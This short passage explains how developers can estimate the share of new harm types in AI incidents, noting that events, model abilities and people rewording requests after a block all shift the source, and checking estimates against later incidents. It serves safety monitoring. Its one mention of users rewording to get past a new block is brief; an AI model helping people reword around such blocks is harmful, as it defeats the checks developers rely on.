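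The source also changes over time. New events and new model abilities create types of harm that could not have appeared in the old sample, and some people change their wording once a new entry blocks it. Developers can check how much this matters by comparing each estimate with later incidents. If they estimate from January's incidents that 4% of February's will belong to new types, but 9% do, the harms are probably changing faster than the estimate allows for.
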